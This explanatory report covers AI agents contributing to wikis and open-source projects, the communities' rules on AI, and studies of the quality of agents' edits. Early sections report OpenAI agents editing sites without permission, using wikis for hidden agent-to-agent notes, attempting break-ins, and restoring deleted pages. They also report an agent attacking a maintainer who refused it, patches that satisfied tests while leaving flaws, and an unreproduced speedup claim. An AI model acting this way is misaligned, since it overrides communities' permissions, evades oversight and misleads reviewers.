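On 5 September, the day after the Reuters story, OpenAI ended the argument about whose agents they were. It acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not disclosed this publicly, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI called the episode the "wiki incident" and classed it as misalignment, meaning that an AI system had failed to do what people intended. It said the industry had no standard for disclosing such incidents and promised to publish a framework within weeks.

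Accounts still differ on when OpenAI found out. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters company officials had learned of the episode some weeks before September. If the researchers are right about why the edits stopped, someone at the company knew in June. OpenAI's statement did not give a date. Reuters' sources also said people inside OpenAI, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. The company denied that its lawyers had discouraged one. On 7 September, the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the wiki, but would not say when the report arrived.

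Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer in Austria, provides the hosting and software for DseWiki and five other wikis that the agents used. Satter and Seetharaman report in *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* that he said on 9 September that OpenAI had not contacted him. Leitner didn't blame the agents, which he thought were doing what their makers had built them to do. He said responsibility lay "with the people and organizations behind it".

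The researchers also found attempts to tamper with the wiki itself. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, considered these to be hacking attempts, but OpenAI disagreed.

Other volunteers soon searched the web for the same odd names and phrases and found similar messages on other sites. Counts ranged from at least 10 sites to 23. One was a wiki that a Massachusetts teacher had set up in 2008 for a chemistry class. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* cautions that most of these finds were only a handful of posts, and that nobody had yet traced the posts on most of the new sites to any company. The evidence that OpenAI's agents took over DseWiki is very strong, but the evidence that they posted on the other sites is much weaker.

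### What the Wikimedia Foundation found

These reports prompted the Wikimedia Foundation to look for OpenAI's agents on its own sites. It published its findings on 5 October, and Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes them at length. The foundation found edits that it believes OpenAI's agents made, none of them on pages that general readers see. Almost all were tests in sandboxes, which are areas for trying out the editing software. The rest were a few changes to a citation tool's settings, which the foundation thought might have been an attempt to make the tool fetch data from other sites.

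Nobody had asked for approval to run a bot. The agents saved their edits in places where few people look. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, a report on the news site The Record, says that the edits "were not published", which could wrongly suggest that Wikipedia's reviewers had stopped them.

Agents also tried and failed to break into a public note-taking tool that the foundation hosts. Other agents used the tool to keep notes about their tasks. The foundation found no evidence that agents had damaged its systems or data, or that they had used Wikimedia's sites to talk to each other, which was a concern after DseWiki.

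The agents may have caused more trouble by reading than by writing. They made millions of automated requests and sent hundreds of thousands of queries to the Wikidata Query Service, which lets people search Wikidata's facts. The service had a partial outage in May. Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026) reports that half of external queries timed out and that six servers were using data more than 20 hours old. The foundation said only that the agents' traffic "may have contributed" to the outage.

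All of this rests on the foundation's own attribution, which it said had been difficult. OpenAI didn't respond to Greig's request for comment.

### Why the cases went differently

Jacobs and MJ Rathbun's operator each gave their agent a field to work in and let it choose its own tasks. This largely explains why the agents acted without permission. Neither operator mentions telling the agent to find out what the community allowed, and an agent can fix a bug or write an article without doing so. Both operators were at least trying to contribute something the commons might have wanted.

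The two agents responded differently to refusal. MJ Rathbun published an attack on the person who had refused it. TomWikiAssist accepted the block, at least in writing, and its complaint cited the community's own rules. Two cases are too few to show whether the line about not backing down in MJ Rathbun's personality file caused the difference. The agents had different operators and probably different models, and either operator may have influenced what their agent wrote.

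That doubt hardly applies to DseWiki, because nobody could plausibly have typed 17,000 edits by hand and OpenAI described the episode as a failure of its systems to do what people intended. It is less clear how far the case generalizes to other agents. The researchers thought the tasks looked like the tests that AI companies use to train and evaluate models. Agents in such tests may have more reason to look for shortcuts than an agent asked to tidy up an article.

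The DseWiki agents needed somewhere to leave notes, and a neglected site that accepted edits was enough. They weren't trying to improve the wiki. A bot approval process would have made no difference to them, because it works on operators who want their edits to stay and are willing to ask for permission. The agents saw a deleted page only as an obstacle to their task, so they made a backup.

The communities also had very different defenses. English Wikipedia had patrollers who read new articles and administrators who could block accounts, and they stopped TomWikiAssist within days of noticing it. DseWiki had one moderator who could delete content, and the edits apparently ended only when the agents' operator intervened.

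## Whose permission does an agent need?

Neither Bryan Jacobs nor MJ Rathbun's operator asked a community before sending an agent to work on its articles or code. They could argue that they didn't need to, because Wikipedia puts an "edit" button on nearly every page and GitHub lets strangers open pull requests, which seems to invite everybody. The opposing view is that these communities invited only people, on terms that the community set and may change.

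### The case for judging the edit alone

Suppose an agent changes "Mill Road" to the street's new name in the town's Wikipedia article and cites the council's published decision. Readers are better off and have no obvious reason to care who made the edit. Wikipedia has never asked its editors for qualifications, and many use pseudonyms, so editors are used to checking a stranger's work against its sources. The AI agent MJ Rathbun made a rude version of this argument when it told matplotlib's maintainers to judge the code and not the coder.

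Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel (the operating system's core) and still leads its development, made a related argument in October 2026. According to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026), he dismissed rules against using AI for particular tasks as "idiotic". He suggested sarcastically that developers should also give up compilers, which turn source code into machine instructions, to prove that they understood their own programs. In his view, developers should understand what they are doing, whatever tools they use.

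This helps a programmer who reads the code their AI tool produces, but it does little for an agent working alone, because Torvalds's test requires a developer who understands the change. An operator who hasn't read the code fails that test even if the code is excellent.

Someone also has to judge the edits. A reviewer who ignores where an edit came from must check whether the source exists, whether it supports the statement, and whether the contributor had the right to give the text away. In practice, reviewers save time by relying on what they know about the contributor. This works for a person who has made careful edits for years, but less well for an agent that keeps choosing new tasks.

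### The case for asking first

LLVM, a project that makes tools for building compilers, explains its rules on AI in unusual detail. According to its policy, before language models, maintainers of open-source projects would often review any change a stranger sent, because sending one suggested that the person might stay and help. The review was partly an investment in that person, but a contributor who just pastes the reviewer's comments into a language model learns nothing from them. LLVM calls a contribution "extractive" when reviewing and merging it takes more work than it is worth to the project, a term from Nadia Eghbal's book *Working in Public*.

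The same reasoning justifies reserving some tasks for beginners, which was one of matplotlib's grounds for refusing MJ Rathbun. LLVM forbids everyone, including newcomers, from using AI tools on issues labelled "good first issue", and notes that these issues are generally not urgent. The argument depends on that, because if a maintainer put the label on a serious security bug, users would stay exposed while a beginner practised.

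A broader reason is that contributors should be able to answer for their work. A person who makes a bad edit can explain it, repair it and do better next time. When an agent makes one, its operator has to do these things, but MJ Rathbun's operator had told the agent to deal with comments itself. An operator who reads each change before submitting it and replies to reviewers personally is an ordinary contributor with a powerful tool, so this argument counts only against unattended agents.

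A community may also simply prefer human work. In Adair's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (2026), Barkeep49, an influential Wikipedia editor, says it is important to Wikipedians that people write their content. He could hold this view even if machines wrote equally accurate articles. The volunteers do the work, and it is hard to see why an operator who does none of it should overrule their preference, even if outsiders find it sentimental.

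The volunteers who set the rules are not the only people affected by them. A few dozen editors settled English Wikipedia's current rule on AI text, and its readers had no say. The open licence partly answers this objection, because an operator who thinks the rule foolish can copy the entire encyclopedia and let agents edit the copy. She can't bring the readers with her, which limits the value of this freedom, but she can also argue for a different rule on Wikipedia's discussion pages.

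The case for asking first is stronger for an agent that works unattended. Being able to save an edit does not imply permission to automate edits. English Wikipedia, for example, has long let people edit pages directly but has a committee that approves bots.

### A correct edit made against the rules

The hardest case is an agent that corrects a street name without approval. Reverting the edit would restore the wrong name just to enforce the approval rule, but leaving it would show operators that they can skip approval as long as their agents are right.

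The community can treat the edit and the account separately. Once a person has checked the new name, there is nothing to gain by removing it. An administrator can still block the account to prevent the next thousand edits, which nobody has checked, rather than to punish the correct one.

If the agent has already made the thousand edits without approval, however, volunteers can reasonably revert them all, even though they will lose some good ones. To keep the correct edits, they would have to check every one, so the operator would have forced on them the work that approval is meant to limit. OpenStreetMap's code of conduct for automated edits already permits such reverts.

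A rule that exempted correct edits would not work, because every operator expects her own agent to be correct. Libera.Chat, a chat network that many open-source projects use, has had a similar problem. It forbids bots to join a channel without permission from the people who run it, and it tells operators to assume that a language model may take any action its software allows. Libera.Chat's *Monthly General Meeting, July 2026* (2026) records that people kept connecting agents anyway, and that several of them wrote to the staff suggesting that the policy didn't cover their software. The staff decided not to name the forbidden programs in the policy because they thought that operators, and the agents themselves, would treat anything not listed as allowed.

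### What developers tell their models about other people's rules

An agent's conduct also depends on the rules its developer trained it to follow. OpenAI publishes its rules as the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its document a constitution. Both rank the parties whose instructions a model should follow, roughly in this order: the developer, the business that builds a product on the model, and the user. Text on a website comes from none of these parties, so under both documents the model should treat it as information, not as an order. Otherwise, a vandal could control visiting agents by writing instructions into an article.

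A wiki's bot policy does not bind an agent the way instructions from the agent's operator do. But OpenAI and Anthropic both ask their models to consider other people. OpenAI wants agents to keep within an agreed scope and limit their side effects. Anthropic asks Claude, in the January 2026 version of its constitution, to behave as a conscientious professional would, which includes following relevant policies and not harming or deceiving third parties on behalf of the person it works for.

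Suppose the council's press officer tells such an agent to update the Wikipedia article, and the agent comes across the bot policy. On a fair reading of either document, the agent should tell her that she needs approval first. But it has to find the policy, and it has to reach this conclusion from general principles each time. The documents also describe what the developers are aiming for, which they don't always achieve, as OpenAI found with DseWiki.

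### What Wikipedia's editors decided

English Wikipedia tightened its rules in stages. In 2023, its editors thought a ban on language models would be too harsh because some editors found the tools useful. In August 2025, they adopted a rule that lets editors nominate suspected machine-written articles for speedy deletion, which skips the usual week or so of discussion. The rule targets text that nobody checked before posting. Typical signs are sentences meant for the model's user, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on", and references to works that don't exist. Ilyas Lebleu, an editor who founded a volunteer project to clean up AI text, called speedy deletion a "band-aid".

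On 24 November 2025, Wikipedia editors approved a two-sentence guideline that language models "should not be used to generate new Wikipedia articles from scratch" (quoted in Willison 2025). It did not prohibit using a model to write a new section of an existing article. Meanwhile, complaints about language models were overwhelming the editors who handled them, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. Lebleu, who told Adair that "an AI agent can just run wild 24 hours per day", proposed a stronger rule, partly because of agents.

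Editors accepted the proposal on 20 March 2026. Under Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models, "the use of LLMs to generate or rewrite article content is prohibited", with two exceptions:

- An editor may ask a model to suggest changes to her own writing and may adopt some of them after checking them, provided that the model adds no content of its own.
- An editor may use a model to translate an article from another language's Wikipedia, if she knows that language well enough.

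The first exception originally covered "refinements", but by 27 March, when Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quoted it, it covered only "basic copyedits". The guideline warns that a model may go further than the editor asked and change a sentence so that the cited source no longer supports it. Because it is a guideline, it also allows occasional exceptions beyond the two it lists.

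Quartz gives the vote as 40 to 2, while other reports give 44 to 2. Some critics thought the rule wasn't strict enough, including David Lovett, a veteran editor, who told Adair that he liked its spirit. In 2023, by contrast, longtime editors including Richard Knipel worried that Wikipedia was losing its boldness and resisting change by reflex.

The older bot policy covers who or what saves an edit, while the guideline covers who writes the text. A person who pastes in a chatbot's paragraph is not running a bot but breaks the guideline. An agent that only repairs dead links needs approval as a bot, even if it writes no article text. An agent that writes articles unsupervised, as TomWikiAssist did, now breaks both rules.

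German Wikipedia had adopted its own ban in February 2026. Its editors were much more divided, with almost two-thirds of voters supporting the ban, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*. The ban exempts machine translation and lets editors use AI to look for errors and do research. Wikimedia Commons, which stores images and other media for all the Wikipedias, accepts AI-generated files if they have a clear educational purpose and comply with copyright law. An operator therefore can't assume that one Wikimedia site's rules apply on another.

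OpenStreetMap's code of conduct for automated edits already covers many agents. It applies to changes made without looking at each object, so an operator could claim exemption because her agent looked at each street before renaming it. Mappers would probably answer that they meant a person looking. Wikidata requires operators to request permission for each bot task, and that request would be hard to write for an agent that chooses its own tasks.

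In Kitson's *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says* (2026), Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales opposed direct edits by AI agents because he didn't think AI was trustworthy enough. He said newer models invented fewer facts than older ones but were still very bad about it. He suggested that agents could instead alert editors to niche news that would otherwise go unnoticed. Wales sits on the Wikimedia Foundation's board, but he doesn't decide whether agents may edit articles, and the editors had already settled that question.

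### When the host itself wants to use AI

The Wikimedia Foundation runs Wikipedia, but its own permission was not enough to launch an AI feature there in 2025. In June of that year, it started testing Simple Article Summaries, which would show readers a machine-written summary of an article without changing the article itself. Nothing technical prevented a launch, but editors objected at once. One called the feature a "ghastly idea", and others feared that readers would trust Wikipedia less once a model's mistakes appeared there. The foundation halted the rollout the same month, though it said it still wanted to make more use of generative AI.

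The editors objected on grounds of authority as well as accuracy. They are responsible for what Wikipedia tells its readers, and none of them had written or approved this text. The foundation also depends on them because it has no staff who could replace them.

Wales said that Wikipedia had been very successful in signing agreements with large technology firms, which he wants to pay for the load they put on its servers. Such an agreement doesn't give a company's agents permission to edit, because that permission belongs to each language's editors and the foundation cannot grant it.

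### Software projects that refuse AI code

Copyright gives open-source projects another reason for caution. Language models learn from code under many licences and sometimes reproduce it, so a contributor who submits a model's output may be giving away code that belongs to someone else.

Gentoo, a version of Linux, has one of the broadest bans. On 14 April 2024, its council forbade contributions made "with the assistance of Natural Language Processing artificial intelligence tools". Gentoo's *Project:Council/AI policy* (2024) gives copyright, ethics and quality as the reasons, and the council can reconsider if someone presents a tool that raises none of these concerns. The ban covers only work done for Gentoo. Gentoo also packages other people's programs, whatever tools their developers used. The ban therefore protects Gentoo's reviewers and its own files, but AI-written code can still reach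 users through those programs.

QEMU, a program that lets one computer imitate another, adopted its ban in June 2025 on narrower grounds. Like Linux, it requires contributors to sign a Developer Certificate of Origin. By adding a "Signed-off-by" line, a contributor certifies that she wrote the change and may license it, based it on work with a suitable licence, or received it from someone who had certified the same. Berrangé argues in the patch *docs: define policy forbidding use of AI code generators* (2025) that no one can credibly certify the second or third of these for a model's output while there is no consensus on how that output is licensed. The policy therefore rejected any contribution that maintainers knew or suspected was made using an AI code generator.

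Berrangé expected the ban to be temporary and thought it best to start strict and relax later. QEMU also allows exceptions. To get one, a contributor explains what she wants to use AI for and tries to agree with the project on why she can still honestly sign the certificate. Bonzini acknowledges in *docs/code-provenance: make the exception process more prominent* that an exception doesn't solve the copyright problem and only means that the project finds the contributor's position reasonable.

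In May 2026, Paolo Bonzini proposed going further in a patch titled *docs/devel: relax policy on AI-generated contributions*. He argued that a blanket ban was easy to maintain while models rarely produced usable code, but that the tools had improved. The proposal would admit AI-assisted tests, documentation, mechanical changes and small bug fixes if contributors disclosed the AI assistance, according to Linuxiac's *QEMU May Relax Its Ban on AI-Generated Contributions*. Most of these changes contain little original expression or are quick to review, so an error about their origin would do less damage.

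### Linux: a person must sign

Many Linux kernel developers never wanted a ban. In 2025, Kees Cook argued that one would be "not useful, realistic, nor enforceable", according to LWN, a news site for Linux developers. Late that year, the maintainers agreed on three principles: a person must be accountable for every patch, purely machine-made patches are unwelcome, and contributors should disclose the tools they used. *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (It's FOSS, 2026) reports that the resulting rules came out with Linux 7.0.

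The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* requires the human submitter to review all AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. An AI agent may not add a "Signed-off-by" line, because only a human can legally certify where code came from. When finding and fixing bugs, the assistant may write a fix, test it and work out which maintainers should receive it, but it "must never send anything itself". Because these rules require a human submitter, MJ Rathbun could not have followed them, even with perfect code.

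Under the Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, maintainers may treat a patch made with AI like any other, ask for extra tests, put it at the back of the queue or reject it outright. This discretion is sensible for each maintainer, but it gives contributors a reason not to disclose their tools.

Many contributors to the Linux kernel evidently did not disclose their use of AI. The project had asked them to tag AI-assisted patches. Linuxiac reports that about 10% of the 18,533 changes in Linux 7.3 carried the tag, and that developers believed far more people were using AI. Some contributors had never heard of the requirement, and others left the tag out on purpose. In an earlier mailing-list discussion of the tag, one developer had pointed out that a contributor could deny using a model and nobody could prove otherwise.

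In October 2026, Sasha Levin, the developer who had pushed for written rules, proposed dropping the tag. Laurent Pinchart objected that the kernel still needed clear expectations, even if some people ignored them. He had a point, because honest contributors will follow a rule that nobody can enforce. But if only honest people use the tag, a maintainer can learn very little from its absence, and those who use it invite closer scrutiny than those who hide what they did. Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, described the change as decided, but Linuxiac cautioned a day later that it had not yet been merged. By November, the section on the tag was gone from the kernel's document. The maintainers still want to know how contributors made their patches, but contributors can now explain this in the covering note.

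The critic LPAR argues in the blog post *Corporate Linux* (2026) that this change endangers Linux's licence, the GPL, which requires anyone who distributes a modified version of the kernel to share the source code on the same terms. The GPL relies on copyright, which purely machine-made output does not have in the United States. The US Copyright Office lets people claim the parts of a mixed work that they wrote themselves, but expects them to identify the machine's parts when they register it. LPAR concludes that nobody can enforce the GPL if the human and machine parts can't be told apart.

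People wrote much of the kernel before language models existed, and they keep their copyright in that code even if someone adds a machine-written file. A company that copied the whole kernel would still need to comply with the licence. The risk to the licence is greater in a new project that a model has mostly written, because it may contain little human work for a licence to protect.

### LLVM: no agents acting alone

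LLVM adopted its policy because nuisance contributions written with language models increased during 2025, according to LLVM's *[docs] Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*. The policy takes some of its wording from a proposal by Fedora, a version of Linux. Fedora's council approved AI-assisted contributions that October, on condition that contributors disclose substantial use of AI and take responsibility for the result.

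Contributors to LLVM may use any tools they like, but they must read and review everything a model produces before asking anyone else to look at it, and they must be able to answer questions about it. They must also label contributions that contain substantial generated material. These rules cover bug reports, design proposals and comments as well as code. LLVM says this bans agents that act in the project's spaces without human approval, such as GitHub's @claude agent. Contributors are also responsible for having the right to submit their code, and LLVM warns them that asking a model to regenerate copyrighted code does not remove the copyright.

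LLVM also bans tools that post code reviews without a person checking them first. By contrast, Posch reports that a bot called Sashiko now reviews kernel patches, and that the kernel's developers have secured a budget to run Meta's models on them. Those developers chose to bring in the reviewing software themselves, but they have not agreed to let other people's agents send them patches, so the two policies differ less than they seem to.

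When a maintainer thinks a contribution breaks LLVM's policy, she posts a standard reply asking the contributor to justify the time it would take to review. If the contributor doesn't improve it, moderators can lock the conversation. The maintainer doesn't have to prove that a model wrote the contribution, which avoids the problem that made the kernel's tag fail. But a newcomer who writes clumsily without AI could get the same reply.

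The LLVM project has made one exception. Its council approved a bot that uses a language model and a conventional checking tool to maintain the files for one of the systems used to build LLVM. Someone published a proposal for that particular task, and the council decided that the bot would be useful. Wikipedia has a similar procedure for approving bots.

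## How good are the edits that AI systems make?

Most of the evidence concerns code, because GitHub publicly records which pull requests projects merged and what later happened to the code. On Wikipedia, researchers have estimated how many new articles contain AI text, and one organisation has checked whether the cited sources support that text. Much of this evidence is old for such a fast-moving technology, because most of the code studies use AIDev, the dataset of agents' pull requests, whose main release ends on 1 August 2025.

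### Which pull requests do projects accept?

*A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) covers the 33,596 pull requests in AIDev that went to repositories with more than 100 stars. For each agent, the researchers calculated the share of pull requests that projects merged for each type of task, then averaged those shares across the types.

| Agent | Pull requests | Average acceptance | Documentation | New features | Bug fixes |
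|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,799 | 83% | 92% | 81% | 82% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 67% | 74% | 60% | 68% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 66% | 75% | 57% | 57% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 55% | 71% | 54% | 43% |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 45% | 61% | 38% | 42% |

Every agent did better on documentation than on new features or bug fixes. Changes meant to make a program faster had the lowest acceptance rate for every agent except Claude Code, which submitted only three of them.

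Codex's acceptance rate in the table is nearly twice Copilot's, but the rates are hard to compare as measures of quality because the products submit their work differently. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Merged, Not Measured* that Codex, Cursor and Claude Code open pull requests from the account of the person using them, who usually merges the change too. These three agents have the highest acceptance rates. Copilot and Devin have bot accounts, so someone else decides whether to merge their work.

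Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran found no review comments on 90.6% of all the pull requests, and on 98.2% of Codex's. Some reviewers may have read the code and had nothing to add, but the data can't distinguish them from people who merged it unread. Codex opened about 65% of the pull requests in the sample, so averages over the whole sample mostly reflect Codex's pull requests.

Rejection is also weak evidence of an edit's quality. For *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 717 closed pull requests from repositories with at least 500 stars, and two people independently classified each one. Of the 353 rejected pull requests, only 35.7% showed a clear failure by the agent, such as a failed test or a reviewer's comment that the change didn't work. Another 31.2% were closed for workflow reasons, such as replacement by another change or long inactivity.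 The remaining 33.1% had no visible reason for rejection.

The researchers conclude that rejections substantially overstate agents' errors. That may be right, but maintainers may also close bad pull requests without giving a reason. If every unexplained rejection was the agent's fault, the share of failures would be 69%, so the true figure is between 36% and 69%.

They also read 364 merged pull requests and found no reviewer feedback or corrections in 79.1% of them. In 15.4%, a reviewer asked for changes or made them, often to add missing tests, fix the settings for automatic checks or follow the project's conventions.

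### Does merged code do what it promises?

Qi and colleagues studied 1,262 pull requests opened no later than October 2025 in which agents tried to make a program faster or less wasteful. These edits are useful for judging quality because anyone can run the program before and after the change and measure the difference.

A project's record of merging agents' pull requests predicted maintainers' decisions better than the contents of the fix did. Maintainers accepted 33% of fixes in projects that had merged few of agents' earlier pull requests and 84% in projects that had merged nearly all of them. The type of problem, the tests and any measurements in the pull request made no detectable difference. The one difference in the code was that merged fixes tended to replace existing lines, while rejected fixes more often only added new ones.

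In one case, Devin reported that it had made a scheduling function 85 times faster, cutting its running time from about 6 seconds to 70 milliseconds. One maintainer suggested a stricter limit for the new speed test, another approved the change, and the project merged it 1.1 hours after it was submitted. Neither maintainer reported repeating the measurement.

The researchers repeated the measurements for 30 merged fixes. Eighteen delivered the promised improvement, three delivered less, and nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed what the program did with inputs that the tests didn't cover, which a change meant only to save time normally shouldn't do. The sample is small and includes only fixes that also changed a test, so these proportions may not hold for other merged fixes. The researchers also tried 23 rejected fixes and could reproduce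 the claimed improvement for only six, but they used a cruder procedure, so the two results aren't comparable.

*Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) found problems in a much larger sample of 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents. The researchers ran SonarQube, a program that detects flaws in code, on each project before and after the merge. Most of the new flaws made the code harder to maintain. Bugs were less common but often severe. Some agents seemed to introduce more flaws than others, but the difference largely disappeared once the researchers accounted for the size of the changes.

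### What happens to agents' code later?

If merged code is bad, someone should eventually have to remove or repair it. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) followed merged pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025 for 90 days each. Projects reverted 11.5% of those written by people, 6.1% of Codex's and 14.5% of Devin's. The rates for Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code did not differ significantly from the human rate.

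These figures are approximate. For each pull request, Kraishan took the file it had changed most and searched the descriptions of later changes to that file for signs of a revert. This misses code that someone rewrote without saying so, and it could count the revert of a different change to the same file.

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) also found agents' work about as good as people's. It compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with the same number by people, all from popular Python projects, using data up to November 2025. The agents' changes were no more likely to introduce bugs, and by some measures less likely, though most of the differences were not statistically significant.

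A study with newer data is less favourable to agents. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) tracked each line that agents and people added to 182 active projects between May 2025 and May 2026. Developers changed or deleted the two groups' lines at similar overall rates, but agents' lines needed corrections, mostly bug fixes, at a 49% higher rate. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's. An automatic scanner also reported serious security weaknesses 1.5 times as often per line in agents' code as in people's.

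The study's 95% confidence interval for the 49% difference runs from 5% to 112%, so the true difference could be slight or very large. The result also depends on which later changes the study counted as corrections. Xia and Miller used software to classify the changes by their descriptions and file names, with a language model for unclear cases. One of them labelled 100 changes by hand, and these labels closely matched the software's.

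Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) show in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* how such sorting can go wrong. In an earlier study, they found that a keyword search for "auth", intended to identify security work, also matched the "Co-authored-by" line that agents add to their changes. This error made agents' code appear to need far more preventive maintenance than it did.

The new study used 88 methods to analyse the same 854,139 lines of code from 215 projects. Code from agents that a developer supervises, mostly Copilot, usually lasted longer than human code. For Devin, which works more independently, whether the code lasted longer depended on the method. Repeating Xia and Miller's analysis on this older data likewise showed no significant difference in how long code lasted. Whether agents' code needed more corrections depended on how the changes were sorted. The new study also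 cites Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' study of 218 projects, in which the odds of needing a confirmed fix within 30 days were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests as for people's.

The newer evidence suggests that agents' code needs more bug fixes than people's, but doesn't establish how many more. None of these studies gave agents and people the same tasks. If developers give agents simpler, better-defined tasks, equal bug rates would mean that agents do worse on equally hard work. Some of the "human" code also surely came from people who used AI without saying so, which makes the two groups look more alike.

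Reviewing agents' code seems to reduce the upkeep it needs. Xia and Miller found that agents' code needed roughly 6% more upkeep, relative to people's code, for each additional 10 percentage points of pull requests that a project merged without review. Projects that skip reviews may be careless in other ways, so this doesn't prove that reviewing agents' code would have prevented the extra upkeep.

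### Can newer models repair security flaws?

Security was a small part of agents' work in 2025. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found 1,293 security-related pull requests in AIDev, about 4% of the total. Most added safeguards, tests or documentation rather than repairing a known vulnerability. Projects merged the security-related pull requests less often than agents' other pull requests and took longer to review them.

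By mid-2026, Anthropic (in Project Glasswing) and OpenAI (in Project Daybreak) were using their models to find and repair vulnerabilities in widely used software. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the password-manager company 1Password, tested how well ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 could repair six serious and complex vulnerabilities. It counted a repair as successful only if it blocked every known way to exploit the flaw and didn't wrongly change anything else about the program. Few repairs succeeded. Some failed repairs blocked only one of several routes to the flaw, and others added a check that satisfied the tests but left the underlying cause in place.

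The researchers made the test difficult on purpose, and in some trials they gave the models incomplete or incorrect information about the flaw, as a hurried developer might. 1Password's follow-up article, *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities*, reports feedback that the company's restrictions, including cost limits and default settings, may have held the models back. The test also covered only six difficult cases, so it can't show how well models fix ordinary flaws.

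The results look better when specialists work alongside the models. The security firm Trail of Bits sends its engineers to open-source projects with finished patches as well as bug reports. Its *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that projects had merged 37 of these patches by 22 June 2026. A larger Trail of Bits tally lists 2,036 potential bugs reported across 70 codebases. Projects had merged fixes for 466 of them, and fixes for another 213 were still open. The total includes reports that were closed during triage, so it doesn't show how many were correct. The firm counted its own work, which was done by experts using AI tools, not by agents working alone.

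Raw findings from AI systems need a lot of sorting before they are useful. Wolf and Cochran (2026) report in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* that a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of AI findings to just 99 checked reports for six projects. In *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Poireault (2026) cites a count by the researcher Patrick Garrity, according to which Project Glasswing had reported thousands of vulnerabilities but led to only 217 fixes after seven months. Maintainers may not have had time for the reports, so the low number of fixes doesn't show that the reports were wrong.

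### How much AI text is in Wikipedia, and is it accurate?

The best-known estimate comes from *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024), in which researchers at Princeton University examined 2,909 articles created on English Wikipedia in August 2024. They used two programs that try to recognise AI text, GPTZero and Binoculars. They set each to flag no more than 1% of articles from before March 2022, when chatbots were not yet in wide use.

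GPTZero flagged 156 of the new articles, or 5.4%. Subtracting the 1% that it might flag by mistake gives the paper's estimate of 4.36%, which people often round to 5%. Binoculars flagged 96 articles, but both programs flagged only 45. Those 45 are the most reliable cases, because the programs never both flagged an article from before March 2022. The 5% figure is rough, since both programs flagged 1.5% of the sample and at least one flagged 7.1%.

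The flagged articles had fewer references than other new articles and fewer links to the rest of Wikipedia. The estimate is more than two years old and doesn't cover AI text that people added to existing articles. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that about one in four web pages that a crawler could reach contained AI text in August 2026. But most websites have no volunteers removing such text, so Wikipedia's share could be much lower.

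Checking whether AI text is accurate requires reading its sources. Wiki Education, a nonprofit that teaches students and others to edit Wikipedia, did this for articles from its own programmes, which bring in about 19% of English Wikipedia's new active editors. Its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, published in January 2026, reports the results. Wiki Education ran 3,078 new articles written since 2022 through a detector called Pangram, which flagged 178. About half of the staff then spent a month reading the flagged articles.

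Only 7% of the flagged articles had invented sources, fewer than expected. Verification failure, where the cited source does not support the statement, was far more common. More than two-thirds of the articles had this problem, and in most of the 178, nearly every sentence with a citation failed. The sources were real and usually on the right subject but lacked the information.

A statement that fails verification can still be true, because the model may have learned it elsewhere and attached the wrong source. But readers can't tell whether it is true, and Wikipedia requires that they be able to check.

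The staff read only flagged articles, so the review doesn't show how often new editors make the same mistake without AI. Some surely do, but people who had read their sources probably wouldn't fail on nearly every sentence. The review covers text that newcomers took from chatbots available up to mid-2025. An agent that opens each source before citing it might do much better, but the review has no examples of that.

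From autumn 2025, Wiki Education automatically warned participants when Pangram flagged their text. Based on the earlier trend, it had expected about 25% of them to add AI text to live articles, but the figure was 5%. Six months later, Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) reported that Pangram flagged just over 10% of the text students added, including practice pages, down from a peak in spring 2025. The organisation still described verifiability as its central concern but did not publish a new failure rate. It lets students restore flagged text if they can point to the source passage that supports each claim.

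### Can AI find errors that people missed?

Models can also check what people wrote. *Improving Wikipedia Verifiability with AI* (Petroni et al., 2023) describes an early example, SIDE, which compared a statement in Wikipedia with its cited source, estimated how well the source supported it, and searched the web for a better one. The researchers trained SIDE on Wikipedia's existing citations, then asked people to compare its suggestions with the 10% of citations it rated least likely to support their statements. People who had a preference chose SIDE's suggestion about 70% of the time.

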